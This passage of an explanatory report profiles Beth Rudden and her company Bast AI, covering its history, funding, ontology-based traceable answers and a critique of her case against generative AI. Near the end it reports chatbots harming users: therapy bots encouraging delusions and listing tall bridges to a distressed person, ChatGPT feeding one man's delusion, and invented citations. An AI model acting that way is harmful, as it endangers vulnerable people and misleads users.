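# Beth Rudden and Bast AI: an explainable, human-centered AI company and its approach

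## What is Bast AI, who founded it, and what is known of its customers and funding?

Bast AI is a small software company in Denver, Colorado, that builds explainable artificial intelligence. Beth Rudden, a former IBM executive, launched it in October 2022 and is its chief executive and chair. Organizations install its main product, the AI Engine, on their own hardware or cloud account and connect it to their own data. People can then ask questions in ordinary language and, the company says, see which version of which source each answer is based on. The company's slogan is "AI that shows its work", according to DataStax's podcast guest page *Beth Rudden*.

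Explainable AI is AI built so that people can learn why it gave a particular output. The term also covers methods for finding this out. People usually contrast it with large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Critics call these models black boxes because users can see the input and output but cannot follow the reasoning in between.

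Rudden's alternative draws on three older ideas from philosophy, library science and computing. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations that can hold between them. For a family's box of recipe cards, it would list dishes, ingredients and cooks, and state that a dish can contain an ingredient and a cook can write a recipe. A knowledge graph is a store of particular facts, usually organized by an ontology, such as that the lasagna contains ricotta and that Aunt Rosa wrote the recipe. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who made it and which version it is. A note on Rosa's card might record that she copied the recipe from a 1987 cookbook and halved the salt in 2003, which would let someone who finds the lasagna bland trace the change.

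### From archaeology to IBM

Rudden came to computing from the humanities. She has a classics degree from Florida State University and a master's in anthropology from the University of Denver, according to *Beth Rudden*, a speaker profile from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy center at the University of Colorado. She specialized in archaeology. Archaeologists need to know which layer an object lay in and what was around it, and Rudden thinks about data in much the same way. In an interview with CanvasRebel, an online magazine that profiles entrepreneurs, she called data "an artifact of human experience" and objected to AI methods that strip it of its context.

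Rudden worked as a programmer during the dot-com boom and built reporting systems at IBM. She told CanvasRebel that the people who needed the reports had trouble explaining what they needed, and that everyone used different jargon. That problem and her training in languages drew her to ontologies, which define what words refer to. She became a Distinguished Engineer, a senior technical rank for which IBM's engineers and business leaders review a candidate's projects, patents, papers and commercial value. She also spent seven years as a global technical executive.

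Her biographies agree on the outline of this career but differ on the details. She told CanvasRebel that her journey began at IBM 20 years ago, while WeAreDevelopers' *Beth Rudden*, a profile on a site for programmers, puts her time there at 25 years. Several profiles also attach a figure of $2 billion to her IBM work, but not always to the same thing. Silicon Flatirons describes a profitable $2 billion enterprise that grew out of her vision for analytics and AI. Concordia's *Beth Rudden*, a profile from an organization that hosts an annual summit, describes a $2 billion IBM "transformation" in which she had a pivotal role. Neither page names the business unit, the year or an IBM document, so the figure is hard to use.

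Rudden treats an episode that began in 2018 as a model for changing how people think about AI. That year, IBM made her chief data officer of its managed services division, a business she puts at $34 billion, and asked her to create its standard for data governance, the rules for who may use which data and who is responsible for its quality. In *Moving From Adoption to Adaptation for Explainable AI*, she recalls that the company presented the job as a compliance exercise in which she would build the framework, get the sign-offs, and roll it out.

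She had seen programs of that kind fail. She thought employees ignored them because nobody had explained why the rules should matter to them personally. So she looked for people who were already uneasy about the black-box systems being released under their names, and invited them to join a group. She brought in speakers from outside IBM, opened a closely moderated Slack channel, and used the company's in-house research arm, the Institute for Business Value, to produce studies. People could describe their worries in plain language in working sessions and hundreds of conversations. Taking part was voluntary, and those who did took the subject back to their own teams. Rudden says this produced the largest trustworthy AI Center of Excellence (a corporate group that spreads expertise through the rest of the company) anywhere.

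Rudden is the only source for that superlative. The column has no head count for the center, no comparison with centers at other companies, and no information on whether IBM built different products as a result. The movement also had more help from management than the story's moral suggests, since IBM had given Rudden an executive title and the use of its research institute.

She draws a distinction from this experience between adoption and adaptation. She uses "adoption" for a transaction in which somebody builds a fixed product and then pushes people to accept it. Adaptation is what organisms do when their surroundings change and they have to reorganize to survive. She illustrates this with a story the business speaker Simon Sinek tells about a company of 100,000 employees that hired him to create a training program for its younger staff. Sinek taught one class of 100 seats. Applicants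 had to write essays and fly to New York on their own time, and he excluded everyone born before 1984. At the end he asked for volunteers to build the rest of the program, and fifty people raised their hands. Two weeks later, managers across the country were calling to ask why nobody had invited their staff.

Rudden argues that early adopters change the conditions in which the majority works until the old way stops working, rather than persuading the majority. She contrasts this with Geoffrey Moore's *Crossing the Chasm*, a 1991 marketing book about the gap between early adopters and mainstream buyers, which recommends a complete product that lowers the risk for cautious customers. She grants that this works for ordinary products but denies that it works for a change in how people think about trust and accountability.

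The distinction is useful, but the Sinek story is weak support for it. Limited seats and a closed door can create demand for almost anything, whether or not the surroundings have changed. The distinction is also in some tension with running a software company. Bast AI sells a packaged product, and the Silicon Flatirons profile lists better "end user adoption" among its benefits.

### The launch and the founder's record

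Rudden launched the company one month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She named it after Bastet, the Egyptian cat goddess, whom she describes as a fierce protectress. She told CanvasRebel that her purpose was to demonstrate "a practical alternative to unquestioningly trusting black-box AI". She also described the mission there both as helping those who are new to putting AI into operation and as letting users understand how AI works on their own data and build their own systems with it.

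Rudden gave a narrower account of how the company began in *Beyond AI's Blackbox*, an episode of the podcast The Human Layer. She said she wanted to give AI to frontline workers, such as paramedics and the crews of small-town fire stations. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different businesses. A general toolkit can suit any company with documents to search, while a tool for paramedics has to be finished, tested and dependable before they use it.

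Rudden also wrote *AI for the Rest of Us* with Phaedra Boinodiris. Emerging Technologies North, a nonprofit that runs a monthly meetup on applied AI, lists Boinodiris as the first author. Some profiles leave Boinodiris out, including Rudden's biography at Enterprise AI World, a trade publication that carries her columns.

The biographies also disagree on whether Rudden had a co-founder. Constellation Research's *Beth Rudden* gives her title as chief executive and co-founder, but the paragraph below the title describes her as founding the company, with no mention of anyone else. Silicon Flatirons, WeAreDevelopers and Enterprise AI World all list her as founder, and no profile names a second one. These profiles are not independent evidence, since several probably draw on a shared press biography. The Constellation Research paragraph, for example, also appears word for word in IAPP's *Beth Rudden*,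 a speaker page at a professional association for privacy. Rudden is more likely to be the sole founder, but confirming this would require a company record.

The other disagreement, over how many patents Rudden has, can be checked against records. Enterprise AI World and Silicon Flatirons credit her with more than 50, and WeAreDevelopers with more than 30. *Mary E. Rudden*, a page in the US patent database Patent Leaderboard, lists 29 for an inventor of that name in Denver. Of these, 21 are from IBM and eight are from Kyndryl, the infrastructure services company that IBM spun off in 2021. Patent Leaderboard's *Beth Rudden* lists one more, a 2019 patent on identifying private information that has the same title and the same two co-inventors as a 2022 patent under the longer name. The two names almost certainly belong to one person, which would give her 30 US patents.

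So "over thirty" is right to within one, but US grants alone do not support "over 50". The larger number may come from adding applications to grants. Trea's *Mary E. Rudden*, a page in a second database, lists the same 29 grants plus 30 published applications, for a total of 59. Only four of those applications have titles that match no grant, and nearly all the others are earlier stages of patents already counted. Patents in other countries could also raise the total.

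All 30 patents are listed under IBM or Kyndryl, and none under Bast AI. The titles in Patent Leaderboard's list range from forecasting food allocation to dynamic camouflage, but a few are close to what Bast AI now sells. One, from 2022, concerns optimization in a "high dimensional ontology". Two others, from 2022 and 2023, concern knowledge graphs that specify too much or too little, and IBM's first application on that subject dates from 2020 at the latest. These are good evidence that Rudden was working on ontologies and knowledge graphs before she started the company and before the rush that followed ChatGPT, but they are not evidence about Bast AI's own software.

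### Sectors, customers and partners

Bast AI probably began with a general pitch and later moved to healthcare. In the CanvasRebel interview, Rudden spoke of "organizations" and named no industry. Riderflex's *Guest Interview #460*, a podcast page that was online by November 2024, likewise describes a platform on which businesses create and deploy AI systems using their own data. The WeAreDevelopers profile is much more specific, describing healthcare AI that traces every answer to its exact source record. That profile is undated, so the order is not documented.

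The move would make commercial sense. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare write that concerns about transparency, verifiability and accountability still limit the use of AI in healthcare. They add that many systems give clinicians a recommendation without clearly showing the evidence for it. A product that actually tied each answer to a patient's record would address that complaint. This is a reason to expect demand for such products in general, but it does not show that any hospital has bought one from Bast AI.

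None of Rudden's interviews or profiles names a customer. The nearest thing to a deployment is in military medicine. Rudden, whose spouse flew medical evacuations for the US Army, said on The Human Layer that she started with medics in war zones because she had the opportunity, and that one of her first clients asked in 2023 for a version that would run on a device without an internet connection. The feedback she recounted from medics about what they needed from the tool is specific enough to suggest that some of them saw a working version. But she didn't name the client or a military unit, or give a number of users. She said a press release was coming soon, but no release naming a military customer has been found.

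In education, the record consists of public speaking and service. Rudden's page of links to her appearances includes a 2024 session on tailored learning at SXSW EDU, an education conference, and a keynote at COLTT 2023. According to Silicon Flatirons, she sits on the board of trustees of Maryville University. On The Human Layer, she said that she works with librarians a lot and proposed that every library have its own language model, built from local material chosen by librarians. She did not mention a library that had taken up the idea. Emergency response is at a similar stage. She said she would like people to have a digital first-aid kit for disasters, with local language and the locations of aid centers.

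The evidence that Bast AI works in the environmental sector is weaker still. Several profiles use the word "sustainable" to describe AI systems, but none of them mentions an environmental product, project or client.

Rudden has many affiliations, but none of the pages documenting them mentions a contract, a joint product or a payment between the organization and Bast AI. No formal partner of the company appears in the other sources either. She chairs the program of the Enterprise AI World conference and writes for the publication of the same name. Cognitive World's *Beth Rudden* is a membership listing under the heading "Think Tank and Solution Provider". She has been a guest on a podcast from DataStax, a database company, and has spoken at an IAPP conference. Concordia includes her biography among its people. These pages are evidence that she is well known on the AI conference circuit.

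### Funding

The only outside funding on record is a $250,000 grant from May 2024. VCBacked's *Bast AI* (2024), an entry in a start-up funding database, lists the grant as the company's total funding and names the Colorado Office of Economic Development and International Trade (OEDIT) as the investor. "Investor" is the wrong word if this was a grant of the usual kind. The Colorado BioScience Association's *CBSA Congratulates May 2024 Advanced Industries Accelerator Grant Recipients* (2024) describes that year's awards as non-dilutive, meaning the state takes no share of the company.

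The state's announcement makes the entry plausible but does not confirm it. CU Boulder's reprint of the announcement, *The Colorado Office of Economic Development and International Trade announces grants* (2024), reports that the state received 110 applications and, on May 16, 2024, approved $8,980,117 in awards to 34 companies and eight researchers. VCBacked gives the same date for its entry on Bast AI. The amount in the entry is also plausible. GrantExec's *2024 Summer Advanced Industries Early-Stage Capital and Retention Grant*, a listing for the next application round, gives a normal maximum of $250,000, and seven of the ten companies in CU Boulder's version received that amount.

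Bast AI is not among those ten, nor among the recipients that the Colorado BioScience Association names. Its absence means little, because CU Boulder lists only start-ups with university links and the association lists only life-science organizations, so a general software company would appear on neither list. The state's full list of 34 recipients would settle the question, but without it, VCBacked is the only source for the grant.

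The "AI" in the grant program's abbreviation stands for "advanced industries", which range from aerospace to medical devices, not for artificial intelligence. Its early-stage grants go to companies that are turning a proven technology into a product. According to OEDIT's *Advanced Industries Accelerator Grant Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023-2024*, the money can pay for the direct project expenses of preparing a product launch or reaching a commercial milestone that would help the company attract investors. The company must make the product or perform the service in Colorado. OEDIT awarded 59 early-stage grants that fiscal year, for a total of $14,447,568, or about $245,000 each, so a $250,000 grant would be ordinary.

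An award would still have some value as outside evidence. Committees of business, technical and financial experts review the applications in several stages, and well over half of the applicants in the May 2024 round received nothing. If Bast AI was among the recipients, people with no stake in the company judged its technology and business plan promising. However, they were choosing companies likely to grow in Colorado, not testing whether the software's answers are correct or its citations accurate.

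In July 2026, VCBacked still listed the 2024 grant as the company's latest funding. Rudden's interviews and profiles don't mention a venture round, a government contract, revenue or the number of employees. A private company can fund itself from sales or its founder's savings without announcing it, so Bast AI may have more money and customers than the public record shows.

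## How does Bast AI say its system produces an answer that can be traced?

Before anyone asks a question, Bast AI's software breaks a customer's documents into pieces, labels each piece with its origin, and files it under a concept in an ontology. When a question arrives, the software looks for the matching concept and follows the labels back to the source. Rudden has described the parts of this process in interviews since 2023, but not in enough detail for an outsider to judge how well they work.

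### What the AI Engine stores

Rudden told CanvasRebel that the AI Engine has a "fully versioned data pipeline" and a "persistent layer". A data pipeline is a series of steps that turns raw files into something software can search. If the pipeline is versioned, a hospital that replaces its 2024 drug guide with the 2026 edition still has a record of which edition was in use on a given day. The persistent layer keeps these records after a conversation ends.

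In *Beth Rudden, CEO & Chair of Bast.ai, on Ontology-Driven, Agentic AI*, she told the technology analyst Rasmus (2026) that the engine saves every source document, every version of the ontology, every set of passages it fetches for a question, and every step it takes with them. She compares this to accounting systems, where someone tracing a payment finds the approvals, timestamps and names. The ontology's version matters as much as the document's because if a pharmacist moves a drug from one class to another in the ontology, the same question can lead to a different page even though no document has changed.

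Rudden gave the most technical account in March 2023, on the Practical AI podcast episode *Explainable AI that is accessible for all humans*, where she explained what happens when a customer loads a book. The software picks out entities, meaning the people, things and ideas in the text, and places them in a hierarchy of concepts. Each entity stays linked to the page and paragraph it came from. This is roughly what she means by using data "in situ", the archaeologist's term for an object that is still where it was found. A line such as "give two units" is useless if the reader can't check the page to see what to give and to whom.

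People can supervise the sorting, or the software can do it alone. Rudden hasn't given an error rate for either method, or said how much checking her customers usually do.

Other programs reach the engine through four interfaces called Analysis, Chat, Search and Method. CanvasRebel gives only their names, and while the purposes of Chat and Search are easy to guess, the purpose of Method is unclear. A promotional profile by Nishkam in *We Can Explain* adds that the product includes ready-made tools for language, vision and prediction, but doesn't explain how they work.

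### What "ontological" language understanding means

Natural language understanding is the part of a conversational system that identifies what a user is asking. Bast AI's software does this by matching the words of a question to concepts in the customer's ontology. On a hospital ward, "discharge" can mean a patient going home or fluid from a wound, while in the billing office it may mean the date charges stop. Rudden told Rasmus that an organization therefore needs a library of ontologies, with separate ones for teams like clinical pharmacology and billing compliance.

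She uses OWL, a standard language for writing ontologies that also lets software draw simple inferences. If the ontology states that every gunshot wound to the abdomen is a kind of abdominal trauma, the software can apply the abdominal trauma protocol to such a wound, whereas a plain keyword search would miss the protocol if it didn't mention guns.

Bast AI seems to be reviving older methods and combining them with newer language models, although Rudden told CanvasRebel that the company has "created the field" of ontological language understanding. Her claim is hard to reconcile with her interview on Practical AI, where she said many people forgot about ontologies and the Semantic Web, an older effort to make the meaning of web pages readable by machines, once graphics chips made statistical methods fast. She had already worked on the semantic side of language for 15 to 20 years.

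Rudden's patents don't establish how the product works. Besides the knowledge graph patents from her IBM years, Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists a 2023 patent on "metadata decomposition for graph transformation" and a 2024 patent on "phrase based unstructured content parsing". Both subjects are close to what the pipeline has to do. But these patents also belong to IBM or Kyndryl, so Bast AI would need permission to use the inventions, and Rudden doesn't connect them to the engine in her interviews.

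### A medic's question, step by step

In Nishkam's example, a pararescue medic asks about abdominal trauma and receives the exact procedure from an established medical protocol. The illustration below adds the steps Rudden describes, with made-up wording and numbers.

1. Before the mission, a knowledge manager loads version 4 of the unit's trauma handbook. The software stores the passage on abdominal wounds with its page number, 112.
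2. In the field, the medic types "shrapnel in the belly, what now?"
3. The software matches "belly" to the abdomen and "shrapnel" to penetrating injury, and arrives at the concept "penetrating abdominal trauma".
4. In the knowledge graph, a relation such as "treat with" joins that concept to the passage on page 112.
5. The medic sees the passage word for word, with the label "Trauma handbook, version 4, page 112".
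6. The persistent layer records the question, the concept and the versions of the handbook, ontology and models.

For the medics' tool, Rudden showed a picture of the protocol page itself. She explained on The Human Layer that medics learn protocols verbatim, so the tool could allow no variation. Many of them then told her that they already knew the procedures and needed to know how to load a stretcher into a Lakota as opposed to a Black Hawk, both Army helicopters. Her story shows a limit of the approach, because tracing an answer to the handbook doesn't help someone whose question the handbook doesn't cover.

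Bast AI's system should decline to answer a question when its knowledge base doesn't contain the answer. Rudden used the example of a toy store on Practical AI. If a customer asks about a toy the store doesn't carry, Bast AI's system replies that the toy isn't there, whereas ChatGPT may describe a toy that doesn't exist. By 2026 she was describing a set of small agents with one job each, such as greeting the user or answering from the knowledge base. When the knowledge base has no answer, the question passes to another agent, and a flag alerts a knowledge manager, who can assign someone to fill the gap.

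One of those other agents is a "web handler", which Rudden didn't explain to Rasmus. If it fetches answers from the open web, they might come with a link but without the vetting that is supposed to make the sources trustworthy. The flag also appears only when the software finds no match, so it doesn't catch a confident match to the wrong concept.

### Where the language models come in

Bast AI uses large language models. Rudden said in 2023 that she used GPT models to generate "the fluff or the syntax" around the entities her software had extracted. Her rule was that these black-box models could generate text but not determine the answer.

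Rudden also used language models to prepare the system. A conversational tool has to recognize many ways of asking the same thing. IT staff used to write a hundred variations of each question by hand, but a language model can generate them quickly. Once there are enough variations, Rudden said, "you're done", and the software can take easy answers from a stored collection in OpenSearch, an ordinary search engine. This probably explains how the medics' tool could run on a device with no internet connection, since looking up a prepared answer takes very little computing power.

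The engine also contains other models. In 2023 Rudden counted about 50, each of which produces scores, and said that the system predicts a response based on the user's question. So at least part of the matching in step 3 appears to be statistical. A log can record that "belly" led to "abdomen", but whether it can show why a model selected one concept over another depends on how the models work, which Rudden hasn't described. This black box may be much smaller than ChatGPT, but it could still be in the step where a mistake does the most damage.

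Rudden told Rasmus that models are "rented" and that customers should be able to swap them freely, but she didn't name which ones the engine uses now. In the title of a June 2025 post on *Beth's Substack*, she calls the approach "explainable neuro symbolic intelligence". Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit structures such as graphs. This label is more accurate than calling the approach an "alternative" to black-box AI.

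On The Human Layer, Rudden said that the system is deterministic, never goes off script and has "no hallucinations". A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Her claim is believable when the system returns a stored passage. But she added that it can also offer an analogy, or an explanation for a five-year-old, and a language model writes new text for those. If a protocol tells a medic to leave an embedded object in place unless it blocks the airway, the simplified version could leave out the exception while the page number shown underneath is still correct.

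### Why a traceable answer can be wrong

An answer is traceable if a user can follow it back to its source and model version. It is faithful if the cited source was used to produce it, and correct if it is true and fits the question. An answer can have any of these properties without the others. If a chatbot answers from what it learned in training and then cites a page that happens to agree, the answer may be correct, but it isn't faithful. If a tool copies an outdated treatment protocol, its answer is traceable and faithful but incorrect.

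On Practical AI, a host asked Rudden how her system would handle a question about *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Cliff Stoll's book about tracking a hacker. The question was whether Stoll reached out to the CIA or the NSA. She replied that the ontology would store the CIA as the fact, and that the software would give this answer with "100% certainty". In the book, Stoll contacts both. She was improvising, and no software produced the error, but a real system could fail in the same way. If someone entered a mistaken fact, the system would present the error as certain in every later answer that used it.

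As a made-up example, suppose medics ask 1,000 questions, the software maps 95% of them to the right concept, and 98% of the stored passages are current. If the two kinds of error are independent, 931 answers are right (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.98) and 69 are wrong, 50 from bad mapping and 19 from outdated passages alone. If the errors are not independent, the number of right answers is still between 930 and 950. All 1,000 answers, including the wrong ones, have a complete trace.

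The trace helps people catch some of the mistakes. A medic who asks about a belly wound and gets a page headed "Burns" will notice. If medics spot 40 of the 50 bad matches, 29 wrong answers are left. The outdated passages are harder to catch, because an old protocol looks much like a new one unless the medic knows that version 5 exists. If a language model also rewords every passage and preserves the meaning 97% of the time, the original 931 right answers fall to about 903. That is a good reason to show medics the page itself.

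### Retrieval, after-the-fact explanations and rules

The obvious competing approach is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. The British government's GOV.UK Chat works this way. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it combines semantic search with generative AI, and how the team has used live pilots and user tests to rework it since the first prototype in July 2023. Semantic search typically turns the question and the stored passages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

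Rudden tells buyers to ask whether a vendor can trace an answer to a specific piece of the content they supplied. She told Rasmus that vendors who can say yes have "a different architecture". But an ordinary retrieval system can pass this test if its builders log the passages, document versions and model. Its citations can't prove that the model relied on the cited passage rather than on something it learned in training. Bast AI avoids that problem when it displays the stored text unchanged, but so does any search engine that shows its top result without a summary.

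The two designs are also more alike than Rudden makes them sound. When a Practical AI host asked whether her method was a form of grounding, which means giving a language model outside text to work from, she described her pipeline without answering yes or no. In 2026 she spoke of an agent that pulls verbatim "chunks" from a knowledge base, which is how people usually describe retrieval. The engine is probably best understood as retrieval guided by an ontology.

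Bast AI's approach could improve on plain retrieval, which Rudden objects to because "semantic closeness isn't logical relevance". Her best example is a nursing program whose students were struggling. Their syllabus was organized by date and their textbook by topic, but neither matched what they had to recall in an exam. Bast AI linked topics to weeks and weeks to exams, so a student who asked for quiz questions for exam three got only material from the weeks it covered. Plain semantic search would do badly here, because a textbook page on kidney function doesn't resemble the words "exam three". However, an ordinary database table of weeks and exams could solve the same problem, so the example supports organizing knowledge in general more than it supports formal ontologies.

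After-the-fact explanation methods estimate what influenced an existing model's output. Rudden described to Rasmus an auditor who had to tell a vendor's lawyer why an AI had rejected the vendor's application. The auditor had only a confidence score and a feature importance plot, a chart of which inputs mattered most. "That's a description of an answer," the auditor said. Such a chart can help a developer see that a model relies too heavily on, say, a company's address, but it can't identify the policy clause that the vendor failed to meet. Swamy et al. (2025) also look beyond this kind of explanation in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations*. In *AI Deployment That Survives the Next Decade*, Rudden gives a legal reason for doing so: an organization will have to produce the basis for a specific decision about a specific person.

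It isn't clear that Bast AI's engine would have solved the auditor's problem, though. Showing the right page of the purchasing policy doesn't show how the software applied the policy to this vendor. To show that, the system has to apply explicit rules, as MYCIN did in the 1970s. A doctor using MYCIN for advice on infections could type "why?" and see the rule behind its current question. Rudden says symbolic logic matters wherever a domain "has actual rules", but the examples she works through are about finding the right passage.

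Rudden's trace logs sensibly list operations such as retrieving, comparing and ranking, without words like "thinking" that might lead users to imagine a mind at work. An auditor can check a record of what the software fetched, but would still need the scores and an explanation of them to learn why one passage outranked another.

### The claim to better prediction

Rudden told CanvasRebel that ontological language understanding "enables a far better prediction than black box models", but she cited no test. By "prediction" she probably means choosing the right response to a question, which is how she used the word on Practical AI. In this narrow sense, the approach could well do better than a general chatbot that has never seen the customer's handbook, but its advantage over a current language model that can search the same handbook is far from obvious.

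None of Rudden's interviews, columns or profiles reports a published test of the product on either comparison. This is a little surprising, because she recommends that every system continuously run evaluations such as RAGAS. That framework measures whether answers stick to the retrieved text, whether that text is relevant, and whether the answers address the question. If Bast AI follows her advice, it already has scores it could publish.

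Rudden defends a figure of 70% less computing by arguing that a model with an explicit ontology needs less text to determine what the user means. For example, a prompt might shrink from 10,000 words to 3,000. That is plausible, but the saving depends on how wasteful the original system was, and using less computing doesn't necessarily make the answers better.

The closest thing to a measured result comes from the nursing program, which is also the only project in an education record that otherwise consists of talks and a board seat. Rudden says two courses had 50% attrition, and that the project cut dropout by 30% and avoided $3.2 million in costs. She doesn't name the school, give the number of students or mention a comparison group. The 30% could mean a fall from 50% to either 35% or 20%.

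Even if the numbers are right, the software may not be the main reason for them. During the year-long nursing project, Bast AI spent months studying why the students struggled before it built anything, and then reorganized their material around the exams. Rudden similarly emphasizes preparation, saying that customers can reach production in eight weeks but that their experts spend nearly all of that time on questions such as who the user is and which sources to avoid.

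## Why does Rudden reject mainstream generative AI, and how well do her arguments hold?

Rudden thinks the big AI developers skipped the preparation that she spends months on. She argues in her columns that they trained their models on badly chosen text, that later testing can't make up for a design that doesn't record the reasons for its outputs, and that courts and regulators will soon demand that record. Bast AI sells the kind of system she argues for, so her arguments also promote its product and need to be checked against outside evidence.

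### The case for curated sources

In Enterprise AI World's *The Explainable AI Imperative*, Rudden writes that developers could have built on the Library of Congress, peer-reviewed journals and professional archives but scraped the raw internet instead. She thinks they took what was easy to reach because they had no way to extract knowledge from authoritative sources while recording who wrote it, when, and who vouched for it, not because they were careless. A pharmacist can't learn from a model trained this way whether its warning about two drugs came from a clinical guideline or a Reddit thread.

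That problem is real. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model to make it better at predicting text, and every document slightly changes the same numbers. Afterwards, no part of the model stores the guideline with its date.

Rudden proposes four remedies:

- **Source-first design:** Builders choose authoritative material before they build, preferably with libraries and archives as partners.
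- **Versioned knowledge bases:** Curators keep the material current and save each version, as Rudden says her own engine does.
- **Transparent lineage:** Each output cites its documents, carries a confidence score based on their authority, and flags anything that goes beyond them.
- **Domain-specific curation:** Each field has its own rules, so a medical system favors clinical guidelines and a financial one favors audited reports.

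She wants companies to hire librarians for this work because they already know how to select sources, describe them and preserve their context.

Her account of how the models were built is too simple, though. News publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using millions of their articles, and Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). So developers did use authoritative news sources, which Rudden lists among the things they passed over. They also pay for some material, and the Associated Press announced the first such news deal with OpenAI in 2023.

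Developers filter the web as well. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described selecting web pages that resembled higher-quality text and giving extra weight to books and Wikipedia. In 2024, Meta described several rounds of filtering for Llama 3. The resulting data mixes professional and amateur writing, and outsiders mostly can't inspect it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies releasing new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A hospital could learn from such a summary what kinds of sites a model was trained on, but not which page an answer was based on.

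Curation wouldn't solve that second problem either, because a model trained only on the Library of Congress would still blend its books together. In 2025, researchers working with EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab, released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of similar size and training budget. This is good evidence that carefully sourced text can produce a working language model, although those Llama models date from 2023.

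Tracing is also possible without much curation. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace, another 2025 project, takes an answer from one of the institute's models and, within seconds, finds word-for-word matches in trillions of words of training text. It works because the institute has the full training data and publishes it. But a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. If 40,000 documents say that aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, removing any one of them would leave the model's answer unchanged, so there may be no useful answer to the question of which source informed it.

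Guide Labs, a start-up that builds interpretable models, says its billion-parameter language model can identify which training data most affected an output, but its announcement includes no accuracy figures. If the method works at the size of today's leading models, Rudden is right that developers could design models to be traceable from the start, but wrong that they need an ontology to do it.

The news publishers believe OpenAI can already do part of this. They accuse it of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI calls the allegations false. Even if the publishers are right, such a search would have the same limit as OLMoTrace.

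Rudden's hope for an alliance with libraries has some support, but not because librarians oppose training on copyrighted work. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries joined a brief backing OpenAI's claim that training is fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a neutral brief arguing that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A company that sells traceable answers would therefore need the rights to any passages it shows word for word. Those rights are easy to get for a hospital's own handbook but harder for a publisher's journal.

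### What curation costs, and when sources don't matter

Building a knowledge base by hand takes a lot of work. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began writing common-sense facts and rules for computers in 1984 and was still adding to them decades later. The job is much smaller for a single organization, but still substantial. In a made-up example, a hospital has 20,000 pages of protocols and an expert can check ten an hour. The first pass takes 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person. If a fifth of the pages change every year, keeping up takes another 400 hours annually. Language models can draft the links and labels at lower cost, but somebody still has to check them.

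Rudden is open about this. She tells companies to "give the project a year", which is more realistic than the eight weeks to production she has quoted elsewhere. A year of work gives reliable coverage of whatever the curators thought to include, but questions like the medics' one about helicopters can still fall outside it.

Authority is also an imperfect guide to truth. A peer-reviewed study usually deserves more trust than a preprint, but in the first weeks of an epidemic a preprint may be the only study of the new disease. Rudden's proposal to track updates and retractions helps with old errors, but a confidence score that measures only a source's standing would still mislead people when a respected source is wrong.

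Rudden's argument is strongest in fields like medicine and law, where a person can't easily verify an answer from the answer alone. A pharmacist can't confirm a drug dose by inspecting it and has to rely on evidence from earlier patients, so the origin of the advice matters a great deal. For some other tasks, nobody needs to know the sources. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof and rejects invalid steps whether they came from a professor, a forum post or a language model, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant. Software tests give weaker assurance, since a program can pass every test and fail on a case nobody tried.

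### Architecture before audit

Rudden aims the line "You cannot audit your way out" at companies that buy a monitoring dashboard and assume that is enough. She grants that these tools catch problems and encourage discipline, but argues that they can't supply the basis for a conclusion if the system never recorded one.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing, which helps her case. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who samples 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 conversations. A patient who received the bad advice would want to know what happened in their conversation, but sampling only measures how often the chatbot fails. Guide Labs also argues for building in explanations from the start, because it says models trained only for performance give justifications unrelated to how they reached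 their output.

But a record of a system's workings may be of little use to the person using it. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, doubt that ordinary users would gain much from seeing inside a large language model, and ask what users can do with an explanation. They imagine Aziz, a software seller whose AI pricing tool shows him the factors behind its suggested price, such as sales quotas and costs. He trusts the suggestion, bids, and loses the client. It would have helped him more to know that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, or that a director had sold to this client at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. None of this was in the model, but he could have found it in a log of who did what, when and why. Such a log also records provenance, but of people's decisions rather than documents.

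Ehsan and Riedl also describe asking ChatGPT to summarize a paper they had written. It invented the authors' names, which they noticed at once. It also added a third dimension, "cultural", to a framework that had two. One of the researchers nearly missed this error, so a link to the paper would not have been much help to a hurried student.

Outside testing can find a different kind of failure. Researchers report in slides on the website of the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, that language models encouraged delusions when tested in therapeutic settings. The underlying study (Moore et al., 2025) included a prompt from someone who has just lost a job and asks which New York bridges are taller than 25 meters. One therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. A source trace would show nothing wrong, because an encyclopedia could support that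 answer. The chatbot failed by answering the question at all, which the researchers found by writing the prompt and reading the reply.

Some harm builds up too slowly to appear in any single answer. Allan Brooks spent more than 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT after becoming convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical principle, according to Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026). To catch this kind of harm, someone has to monitor how a conversation develops, because checking the sources of individual answers isn't enough.

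Rudden is right that buyers should ask about design first, since records are hard to add later. However, her own product also needs audits. Its logs can show that the software matched a question to the wrong concept, but only if somebody tests the software or reads the logs.

### The court cases

Rudden predicts that hospitals, banks and universities will have to show the basis for individual AI decisions. She draws this prediction from two sets of lawsuits, but neither supports it very well.

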